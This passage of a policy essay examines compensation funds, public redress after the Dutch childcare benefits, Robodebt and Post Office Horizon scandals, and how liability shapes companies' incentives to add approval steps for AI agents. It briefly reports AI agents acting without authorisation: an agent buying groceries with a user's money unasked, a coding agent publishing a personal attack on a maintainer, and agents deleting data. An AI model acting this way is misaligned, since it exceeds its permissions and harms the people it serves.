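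## Compensation funds and public redress schemes

A compensation fund pays anyone who meets set criteria, usually without proof of fault. Its designers can decide in advance what a loss is worth, whereas liability insurance depends on what a court would award. In some industries, companies pay into a fund before anything goes wrong. Governments have also used taxpayers' money to set up redress schemes after their own systems harmed thousands of people.

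### The American vaccine programme

In 1986 the US Congress feared that lawsuits against vaccine makers would cause shortages, so it limited those lawsuits and created a fund for people injured by vaccines. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the current rules. A tax of $0.75 on each dose of a covered vaccine pays for the awards. An injured person files a petition against the health secretary, and one of eight special masters, officers of a federal court, decides it.

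The petitioner has to show that the vaccine probably caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

Under U.S. Code's *§ 300aa–15*, awards cover medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, the estate gets a fixed $250,000. Congress has not raised these sums since 1986, and inflation has cut their value by about two-thirds. In the medicine case, a court might award $1,060,000 if the patient had a family to support and $10,000 if not. A fund with this rule would pay $250,000 either way, which would be much fairer to a patient without dependants but would give a family less than a quarter of its loss.

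Anyone claiming more than $1,000 must go through the programme before suing the manufacturer. A petitioner who accepts the result gives up the right to sue, and one who rejects it can go to court but gets no award from the fund. A petitioner can also leave if the special master has not decided within 240 days. In either case, the law still generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

By 1 August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions, compensated 13,310 and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, which helps to run it. Petitioners have done better in recent decades, with 74% of the decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 leading to payment. But a decision takes two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025. An earlier government study, cited in the Congressional Research Service's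 *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), found that petitions filed since 1999 took an average of five and a half years, partly because of a wave of claims about autism.

Claims can still be heavily disputed when nobody has to prove fault. In the year to September 2025, petitioners' legal fees and costs came to about $64 million, nearly a third of the vaccine injury fund's total payments. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury, so those petitioners receive money but no public finding of causation.

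The health secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them, though opponents can challenge the change in court. In January 2021 the outgoing administration issued a rule removing shoulder injuries, but the department later withdrew the rule. A fund's criteria can therefore change with the government.

### The nuclear accident system

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of American nuclear plants pay for accidents in two layers. They buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors and a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay the second layer only after an accident, so each has a financial reason to care how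 safely the others run their plants.

Victims claim through the courts, but after a severe release of radiation the owners must give up most of their legal defences, which makes the system close to no-fault in those cases.

The largest test of this system so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Small, obvious losses were paid within days, but the last lawsuit over disputed losses did not end until 2003. The total bill, including legal costs, was about $71 million.

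No American accident has yet reached the second layer. If one did, owners would pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the cap. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

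| | Vaccine programme | Nuclear accident system |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturers, through a $0.75 tax on each dose | Plant owners, through insurance and payments after an accident |
| What victims must prove | That the vaccine caused the injury, with a presumption for listed injuries | That the accident caused the loss; owners lose most defences after a severe release |
| Limit | $250,000 for a death, and $250,000 for pain and suffering | About $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor |
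| Right to sue | Only after using the programme and rejecting its result, or leaving after 240 days | Victims use the courts, up to the cap |

American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents because a separate compensation system covers them. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies too, but no comparable fund covers those losses.

### Proposals for AI funds

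The European Parliament made an early proposal for a compensation fund in its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, with a fund to pay victims of uninsured robots. Manufacturers, owners and users who contributed to the fund might face limited liability in return. The Parliament left open whether there should be one fund or several, and whether contributors should pay regularly or only once, when a robot went on sale. Each robot would have a registration number that anyone could use to look up its fund.

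The resolution also suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against this idea in 2018, partly because it could help manufacturers escape responsibility. In October 2020 the Parliament rejected legal personality for AI and said that a publicly funded EU scheme was the wrong way to fill gaps in insurance. The Commission never proposed the fund. A registration number would suit a care robot better than a software agent, since a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in a morning. A levy on agents would probably have to be based on how much they are used.

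In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) considers a no-fault fund alongside lawsuits and limited immunity. His main argument for a fund is that victims would not have to work out which of several companies was to blame or show that an agent's design was careless. They would only need to show that they had suffered a harm on the fund's list. Payment should also be faster, and developers could predict their costs.

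The photographs' owner would gain most from this, because a fund could set the payment for irreplaceable personal files at $3,000. The shop would also avoid the cap in its contract if the fund covered business losses. But the list of covered events has to be clear. A destructive command that an agent runs without recorded approval might work as a listed event, somewhat like an injury on the vaccine table. A vague category such as "harm from an AI system" would bring back most of the arguments the fund was meant to avoid.

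Haykel's first worry is that nobody knows how much a fund for AI agents should charge. The vaccine programme has decades of figures. It compensates about two people for every million doses, and the average award in 2025 was about $138,000, so awards cost roughly 28 cents a dose. If the managers of an AI fund expected one $40,000 loss in every 200,000 tasks, they might charge 20 cents a task. If the true rate were ten times higher, each year's income would cover only about five weeks of claims. Haykel suggests that the government collect reports of AI failures and that funds begin with narrow trials.

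One of his examples is a trial for agents that handle money, covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. A $100 minimum would exclude that purchase, which seems sensible because processing the claim could cost more than the amount lost.

A voluntary fund may also lose its safest members, just as an insurer that charges every customer the same price tends to lose its low-risk ones. Compulsory membership solves this but leaves moral hazard, because developers may spend less on safety if a common fund pays for their failures.

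Haykel therefore favours mixing funds with liability. A fund could handle small losses while seriously injured people kept the right to sue, as happens with car insurance in some American states. Or the fund could pay first and recover the money later, as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does when the company responsible for a spill cannot or will not pay. The second arrangement looks better for irreversible harm, since the victim gets help early and the company still has to pay if it can. It works less well against a company with no assets.

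In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout of AIUC drew on the liability rules for nuclear power. He proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems bear strict but limited liability for the worst accidents and be required to carry insurance for it. As with nuclear plants, some victims, or taxpayers, would bear the losses above the limit.

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compensation pools for AI in finance, healthcare and employment, modelled on shipowners' clubs. These clubs began in Britain in 1855, when ordinary insurers did not want to cover shipowners' new liabilities to other people. Twelve such clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Large users of AI, such as an organisation that makes more than 10,000 employment decisions a year with it, would have to join a pool. Victims would claim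 from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover the cost from any member whose negligence caused the harm.

Her pools would cover some losses that insurers and courts often leave out, including opportunities people lose when software unfairly screens them out. They would also spread very large losses. In her example, each pool would bear up to $50 million of a claim, all the pools together would share the next $450 million, and outside reinsurers would cover anything above that.

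Afroze thinks that members would look after safety because everyone pays for a large loss, but sharing losses would not achieve this alone. If 200 equal members share a $10 million claim, a careless member pays only $50,000, so it has little reason to buy a $1 million safeguard. The incentive has to come from her other two measures, which are higher contributions from riskier members and recovery from negligent ones. Recovery still requires proof of fault, but the pool has to provide it instead of the victim.

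Companies that make and use AI would also elect each pool's board, which would decide what risks to cover. Victims would have no seats, so a regulator would probably need to approve the board's criteria.

### Three computer systems that created false debts

An industry pool would not necessarily help someone harmed by a government. Three public schemes show what governments have done in such cases. Officials relied on each of the systems involved to accuse large numbers of people, though none was a modern AI agent.

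The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it scored applications with a self-learning model that treated a nationality other than Dutch as a sign of risk, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Staff investigated the applications with the highest scores. They also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, so the model caused only part of the harm. Much of the harm came from how officials applied the law. If a parent had received €12,000 for a year and could not prove that they had paid €200 themselves, officials could demand the whole €12,000 back.

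Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was used to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and, where it had no better information, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, averaging would make it appear that they had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The agency sent a debt notice and left the recipient to disprove it, often with payslips from years before. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that averaged income was not a lawful basis for a debt.

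The British case began in 1999, when the Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made branch accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches as small businesses, had to make up the difference. Over the following years, more than 900 were convicted of crimes, and some went to prison.

### Cancelling the debts

A false debt is the easiest of these harms to reverse, because an official can delete it from the records and the government can return any money already paid.

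Robodebt came closest to doing this for everyone. According to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. From 2020 the government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining A$1 billion or so, which it had no right to collect.

In the Netherlands, parents who could not repay the tax authority fell behind on rent, energy bills and loans. Public bodies wrote off what these parents owed them, and the government also paid off many of their private debts. Officials had dealt with nearly all requests for debt relief before 2026, according to a minister's letter to parliament reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

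Legislation can also reverse convictions, as the UK Parliament did in May 2024 with an Act that quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions at once. But quashing a conviction does not undo a sentence already served, and a sub-postmaster who lost a shop and a home to pay a false shortfall does not get them back when the Post Office returns the money.

### Flat payments and individual claims

All three governments then had to decide how to compensate people for harm beyond the debts. A flat payment is quick but gives some people too much and others too little. Individual assessment can match the payment to the loss, but it is slow and makes victims prove again what happened to them.

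The Dutch government started with a flat payment, promising in December 2020 at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. About 69,500 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. Officials took until December 2025, five years after the promise, to finish nearly all the basic assessments. Ministerial answers on berthub.eu put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total at just over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised parents. About 60% of them received exactly €30,000.

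Many of the parents who received compensation may not have been victims. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If they are right, nearly half the recipients should not have been paid, at a cost of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back, which is understandable after a scandal about wrongly demanding repayment from parents.

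Parents who lost more than the flat payment covers, such as a business or their health, can claim separately for additional damage. In January 2025, a committee advised the government to simplify these claims into two routes with standard amounts, while keeping individual calculation for complicated cases. The government adopted that advice, according to Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. One route goes through a government desk, and the other through a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up.

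The main delay is now in the foundation route. Parents who use it wait 180 days before anyone takes up their claim, according to a newspaper report that Moinat raised with the government in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The foundation settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the current pace, those claims would take until about mid-2029.

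Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge, was a lawyer at the tax authority in 2017 when she warned that it owed some parents compensation, but her superiors did not act. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that she told parliament in an October 2026 debate that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Some parents are now claiming penalties because the government has missed its own deadlines for paying them. The total budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is about seven times what the basic payments to parents had cost by the end of 2025. The rest includes debts, additional damage, payments to children and former partners, and the cost of running the operation.

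Australia at first paid Robodebt victims very little beyond refunds. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 a person on average. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. She did not recommend a general compensation scheme, because people had suffered in too many different ways and she thought the money would do more good if spent on raising benefits. That is a reasonable way to help poor people, but it pays nothing to victims who have since found work.

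Her report produced evidence that officials might have known the scheme was unlawful, and lawyers for the victims used it to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or about A$1,100 a person on average, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

In 2019, 555 British sub-postmasters settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it and left them about £20,000 each. Later government schemes offered a choice between individual assessment and a fixed sum, which is £600,000 for someone with a quashed conviction and £75,000 for most others. This choice seems better than either method alone because people with modest losses can finish quickly, but it puts pressure on people who are old or ill to accept less than their claims are worth.

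| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Post Office Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 42,000 recognised parents, some perhaps wrongly | About 433,000 | About 10,000 eligible claimants |
| Main offer | At least €30,000, debt relief and claims for additional damage | Refunds, then shares of A$112 million and A$475 million | £600,000 or £75,000, or individual assessment |
| Time | Promise in 2020; many claims still open in late 2026 | Refunds from 2020; second settlement in 2025 | First group settlement in 2019; payments continuing in late 2025 |
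| Cost | Budget heading towards €12 billion | About A$1.34 billion in refunds and compensation, paid or agreed | More than £1.2 billion paid by late 2025 |

### Children taken into care

The authorities also removed some Dutch parents' children from their homes. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who were removed between 2015 and 2020. It later raised the figure above 2,000 as it added more recent years and the government recognised more parents as affected.

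It is hard to say how many of these children would have stayed at home without the scandal. In 2022 the statistics office compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the tax authority's actions had made child protection measures more likely. Such a comparison can miss individual cases, and debt, eviction and stress can make it harder to look after a child. Still, given this finding, it would be wrong to attribute all 2,000 removals to the scandal.

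The sensible response would be to review each file. The government had promised to do that, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not happen for now. The programme interviewed the Deceuninck family, whose daughters Nora, 12, and Zoë, 13, had recently returned from a foster family. Nora had been home for two months. A review that found their removal unjustified would matter to such a family even without further money, because the children would learn that their parents had not failed them.

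The Dutch scheme pays children of recognised parents between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on their age. The money is meant to help them make a new start and is not based on what each child lost. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm that one affected parent's children had suffered, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about the ruling. The decision concerns one family, but other children may now bring similar claims, and the scheme, which is already late, could have to pay many more people.

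### Deaths

The Robodebt royal commission heard from Jennifer Miller, whose son Rhys Cauzzo killed himself in January 2017 while debt collectors were pursuing him, and Kathleen Madgwick, whose son Jarrad killed himself in 2019 after learning of a debt. The responsible agency could not say how many people had died because of the scheme, but Holmes was confident that there had been others. Politico reported in 2022 that some victims of the Dutch scandal had also killed themselves.

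In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the British inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon, and that at least 59 others had considered it. Probably no inquiry could establish more than a possible link. A fund could deal with that uncertainty by presuming a link when a suicide followed a false accusation within a set time, as the vaccine table does for listed injuries. None of these three schemes began with such a rule.

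Some schemes also compensate relatives. The Dutch scheme includes surviving relatives, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), and the British government agreed in 2025 to compensate close family members for their own suffering. The 2024 Act quashed the convictions of sub-postmasters who had already died, so their families now have a finding of innocence. Williams also recommended that the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu develop a restorative justice programme, in which those responsible would meet the people they had harmed.

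## Whether relying on redress weakens contestation beforehand

Redress afterwards can encourage contestation beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for the harm its AI agent causes has a reason to let people object before the agent acts. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would build any approval or objection step that cost less than the harm the step prevented. But companies seldom expect to pay for all the harm.

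### A $2 approval step

Suppose the company in the records case does clean-up jobs for many similar shops. Its agent wrongly deletes a shop's only order records in 1 of every 1,000 jobs, and each deletion costs the shop $40,000, so the expected loss is $40 a job. An approval step would cost the company $2 a job and cut wrongful deletions to 1 in 5,000, reducing the expected loss by $32, to $8 a job.

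A company that pays full damages saves that $32 by building the step, so it builds it. But suppose its contract caps liability at $2,400. It then expects to pay $2.40 a job without the step and $0.48 with it, so the step saves it only $1.92. If the company leaves the step out, it gains 8 cents a job, and the shops' uncompensated losses rise by about $30 a job.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the same error rates.

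| What the company expects to pay | Saving from the step, per job | Does it build the step? |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 for every wrongful deletion | $32.00 | Yes |
| $2,400, because of a cap | $1.92 | No |
| $40,000, but only one victim in 20 claims | $1.60 | No |
| $500, a court's award for the photographs | $0.40 | No |
| The same insurance premium with or without the step | $0 | No |

In general, the company builds the step if

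cost of the step < fall in the chance of harm × payment it expects to make for each harm

Here the chance of harm falls by 8 in 10,000, so the company has to expect to pay more than $2,500 for each wrongful deletion.

### Why companies expect to pay too little

Courts undervalue some harms, and no payment can make up for others. In Cook and Graham's model, the owner of the photographs would value a small reduction in risk at $4,000 per loss avoided. At that rate, the approval step is worth $3.20 a job, which is more than it costs. But if the company would owe only $500 for a loss, the step saves it only 40 cents a job in expected awards.

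A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what it owes. Suppose a $2 approval step would cut fatal cancellations by the pharmacy's agent from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500,000. If the pharmacy would have to pay $1,060,000 for each death, the step saves it $8.48 on average. If it has only $200,000 to lose, the step saves it $1.60, which is less than the step costs. For a patient with no dependants, whose death might cost the pharmacy $10,000, the saving is 8 cents.

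According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, patients seldom file claims for real medical injuries, and only a small fraction of injuries lead to payment. Victims of AI agents may have even less reason to sue. Yao describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly not reviewed the post. Reviewing it would have taken a minute or two, while a lawsuit could take years and recover very little.

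Someone other than the company may also pay part of the cost. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, estimates in a report posted online by the Teamsters union (2021) that employers cover only about 20% of the cost of workplace injuries through workers' compensation. Injured workers, their families and taxpayers bear most of the rest. Liability insurance has a similar effect when the premium does not depend on how careful the company is, which is the usual source of moral hazard. The problem can also arise inside a company if a product manager earns a bonus for speed and the legal department's budget pays for the accidents.

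Bad publicity can make up some of the difference. If each wrongful deletion also cost the company $700 in lost business, the company with the $2,400 cap would expect to lose $3,100 and would build the step. Replit and Railway both added safeguards without a court order, but their deletions had attracted wide attention.

Even with none of these problems, damages that compensate the victim may not give the company the best incentive. *Instrumental Theories of Compensation*, by Craswell, explains why economists once thought they would. In its example, a seller has promised a widget to a buyer who values it at $250. If breaking the promise costs the seller $250, the seller will break it only to sell to someone who values the widget more. According to Craswell, later economists found that the award that best encourages companies to take care may not be the one that best insures victims or encourages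 victims to take care. They therefore look for the sum with the best overall effects, whether or not it counts as compensation.

Relying on redress can weaken contestation beforehand if a legislature or a company treats the promise of redress as a reason not to require an approval step. Redress by itself does not make companies careless, since a company that owed nothing would have even less reason to ask before acting.

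### Liability compared with a rule made in advance

A legislature could instead require approval before certain actions. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), compares liability with this kind of safety regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

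Liability works better when companies know more than regulators. Suppose another agent deletes only duplicate files, and a mistake costs $10. The same $2 approval step would prevent less than one cent in losses per job. A regulator who didn't know this might require approval for every deletion, while a company facing liability could require it only for valuable files. Liability can also cost less to administer, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, while an approval rule adds a cost to every job.

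Regulation works better than liability when companies cannot pay or victims will not sue, because it applies before anyone has been harmed. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that either can be better, but that using both is generally best. A regulator can set a fairly low minimum standard and leave liability to push the riskiest companies to exceed it.

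Shavell thought activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. That suggests requiring approval before an agent cancels a prescription medicine. For the shop's records, uncapped liability might be enough. Losing the photographs is less dangerous than losing the medicine, but a rule is more useful there too because the award would be low. The company's knowledge advantage may also be smaller for AI agents than for older products, since it may not know how its agent will behave in each customer's set-up.

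The $2 doesn't include every cost of asking first. Suppose waiting for an answer costs the shop $5 a job, and owners needlessly refuse one useful clean-up in 50, losing $400 each time. Together these add $13 a job, for a total of $15, which is still less than the $32 of harm that asking prevents. If the delay cost $25 instead, the total would be $35, and asking would do more harm than good. An agent reordering an urgent medicine should probably not wait for a sleeping patient to answer.

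Liability can also make companies ask customers for confirmation too often. A company compensates customers for wrongful deletions but not for the time they spend answering prompts. It can also argue that a customer who approved a deletion shares the blame. It may therefore add prompts that protect it in court but do little to help customers notice a mistake.

Doctors face a similar temptation to order unnecessary tests. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, describe work by Frakes and Gruber on American military bases, where active-duty patients could not sue their doctors. Doctors performed fewer diagnostic procedures on these patients and spent less on their inpatient care, and the researchers found no effect on various birth-related outcomes. Some of the care prompted by fear of lawsuits may therefore be wasted.

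### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that payment can weaken a sense of obligation comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten centres in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for arriving at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

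| Average late pickups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that charged a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never charged one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled, and it did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known the penalty for being late too often, and had feared something serious, such as losing their place. From the fine, they learned that 10 shekels was probably the worst they could expect. Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but then came to see the extra time as a service they were buying. The fine went to the centre's owner, so the teacher who stayed late got nothing.

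Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, got a similar result in another ten centres. They made changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, including letting him phone the managers about the study. They also recorded each family separately, and lateness rose most among the families who had already been late most often. Lateness rose again after the fine ended. In online surveys describing the same situation, though, people say a fine would make them more punctual.

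A French town had the opposite experience. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had consulted parents before introducing the fine and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no comparison group, and lateness was already rare, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the results fit the idea that a fine works better when a harsher penalty can follow it.

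It is unclear how much of this applies to AI companies. A parent may feel guilty about a tired teacher, while a large company may already treat accidents as an expense, so a fine would displace less guilt. What a fixed price implies about the seriousness of the harm matters more. If a provider promises $500 for each unauthorised deletion, its engineers may conclude that each one does only $500 of harm. Regulators could avoid giving that impression by keeping the power to suspend an agent that repeatedly acts without approval.

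### Car insurance and traffic deaths

Insurance gives drivers less reason to avoid accidents, but they still want to avoid being hurt, so insurance may not make them less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) tested this in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, using data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Many states made insurance compulsory during those years, so the researchers could study people who bought it because the law had changed. Traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers.

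The study also covered no-fault laws, which limit the right to sue another driver and make each driver's own insurer pay. These laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if they applied to the whole country.

Neither result was statistically significant when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the few years around each change in the law, although this left them with much less data. Compulsory insurance also had no clear overall effect on deaths, perhaps because people who illegally stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid attention. Earlier studies of no-fault laws disagreed about whether deaths rose, fell or stayed the same. Cohen and Dehejia also stress that insurance has benefits their study did not weigh, such as paying victims who would otherwise get nothing.

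Later research has mostly found similar results. *On the Road Again* examines 48 states from 1982 to 2006 and finds that raising the minimum amount of compulsory cover by 1% was associated with about 0.1% more traffic deaths. It also reviews Weisburd's study of Israeli drivers, in which lowering a driver's accident costs by $100 increased accidents by about 10%. In Quebec, collisions and traffic violations fell after insurers began basing premiums on driving records. Moral hazard therefore depends partly on how insurers set premiums.

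These findings probably hold for AI companies in direction but not in size. A driver can die in the accident, whereas a company that deletes a stranger's files usually risks only money and reputation, so insurance could affect the company's behaviour more. But a company can employ people to compare the cost of a safeguard with the savings from a lower premium, which few drivers do carefully.

### Caps on malpractice damages

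Many US states cap the damages patients can receive for pain, suffering and other non-economic losses. If liability makes doctors more careful, patients should suffer more avoidable injuries after a state introduces a cap.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable, non-fatal adverse events in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. It did not find a similar increase in deaths. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes an earlier version of the study, which used hospital records from 31 states for 1999 to 2010. Five of those states introduced caps during that period, and the researchers compared changes in 22 measures of patient safety there with changes in states whose rules stayed the same. After a cap, preventable adverse events rose by about 16% and malpractice payouts per doctor fell by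 31%.

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms and concluded that most evidence shows no harm to patients from caps on damages. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their work, and hospitals benefit from caps, but the review does include studies that found harm, such as one by Cotet that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. In line with the review's conclusion, Frakes and Jena's *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* concludes from data on damage caps that liability plays at most a modest part in improving care.

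The disagreement arises partly because avoidable injuries are rare, so a study can miss a real increase. A 2020 review by Mello and colleagues found that most of 37 studies showed no significant link between malpractice risk and quality of care. Needleman criticises the review, pointing out that in all but one of the studies of malpractice reforms, the estimates were consistent with worse care when doctors faced less liability. His paper argues for raising California's cap, so he isn't neutral either.

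Rubin and Shepherd estimate that legal reforms in US states between 1981 and 2000, many of which limited liability, were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths. This result is hard to reconcile with simple deterrence. They suggest that lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people may also have taken more care themselves. A cap on an AI company's liability could have a similar benefit if it made useful tools affordable, but that benefit would still need to be weighed against the losses.

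The malpractice evidence probably understates how much a cap matters for an AI company. Most doctors carry insurance, and a malpractice cap limits only one part of the damages, so patients can still recover lost earnings and medical costs. A cap of twelve months' fees can remove nearly all of an AI company's liability to its customers. Doctors also meet their patients and have professional duties to them, while the company may never learn the shop owner's name. But a customer can leave a careless provider more easily than a patient can change surgeons during an operation.

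### Factories, railways and coal mines

In the early twentieth century, most US states replaced lawsuits over workplace accidents with workers' compensation. Employers had to pay injured workers regardless of fault, which gave them more reason to prevent accidents. The payments also reduced how much workers stood to lose financially from an injury.

In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor review studies of how workers' compensation affected workplace deaths. Chelius found that it reduced machinery accidents in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. When Buffum reanalysed the data, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. But in coal mining, Fishback found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% increase in the rate of fatal accidents, using data from 23 states for 1903 to 1930. Buffum put the increase at 19%.

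Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to the cost of prevention. A factory owner could put guards over blades and watch dozens of workers from a catwalk. Mine owners had to prevent roof falls in scattered underground rooms, where conditions changed constantly. Miners were paid by the ton and could save time by loading another car before propping up the roof. Because workers' compensation would pay them more after an injury than the old system had, they took more of these risks. Even with lower insurance premiums for safer mines, owners found it cheaper to pay the claims than to hire many more supervisors.

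Later evidence is more favourable. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used American data from the 1980s and estimated that deaths at work would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. They attributed the difference to the incentive that higher premiums gave employers, which outweighed any moral hazard among workers.

These studies may be the most useful guide to AI agents, because they suggest which safeguards companies will build when they have to pay for harm. A confirmation step before a destructive command is like a guard over a blade, because a company can install it once at low cost. Checking every judgment an agent makes about a customer's unusual files is more like supervising a coal mine, and a company may prefer to pay for the mistakes. Customers could also behave like the miners. A shop that expects full compensation may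 stop keeping backups, although courts can reduce its award for failing to keep them.

### Whether governments respond to paying

A government does not make a profit, so an economic model of a company may not predict its behaviour. Daryl Levinson, an American constitutional scholar, argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that officials respond mainly to political incentives. Money paid to victims comes from taxpayers, and it influences officials only if voters or organised groups put pressure on them about it. Compensation may even make a harmful policy easier to adopt, because it gives the people most likely to oppose the policy a reason to accept it.

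The government that pays compensation may not be the one that made the original decision. Robodebt began in 2015, and a government of a different party agreed to the second settlement ten years later. An official deciding in 2015 whether to let people dispute a debt before it took effect had little reason to think about what compensation would later cost.

Levinson's argument is theoretical, and it does not show that payments never influence governments. A finance ministry may care a great deal about a scheme like the Dutch one, whose cost is heading towards €12 billion. But that pressure came long after officials had demanded the money. A legal duty to hear people before making an automated public decision seems much more reliable than the threat of having to compensate them. Levinson's argument applies less directly to AI companies, whose owners lose money when the company pays, though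 it applies more when a company sells an automated system to a government under a contract that leaves taxpayers with the cost of its mistakes.

### Larger awards

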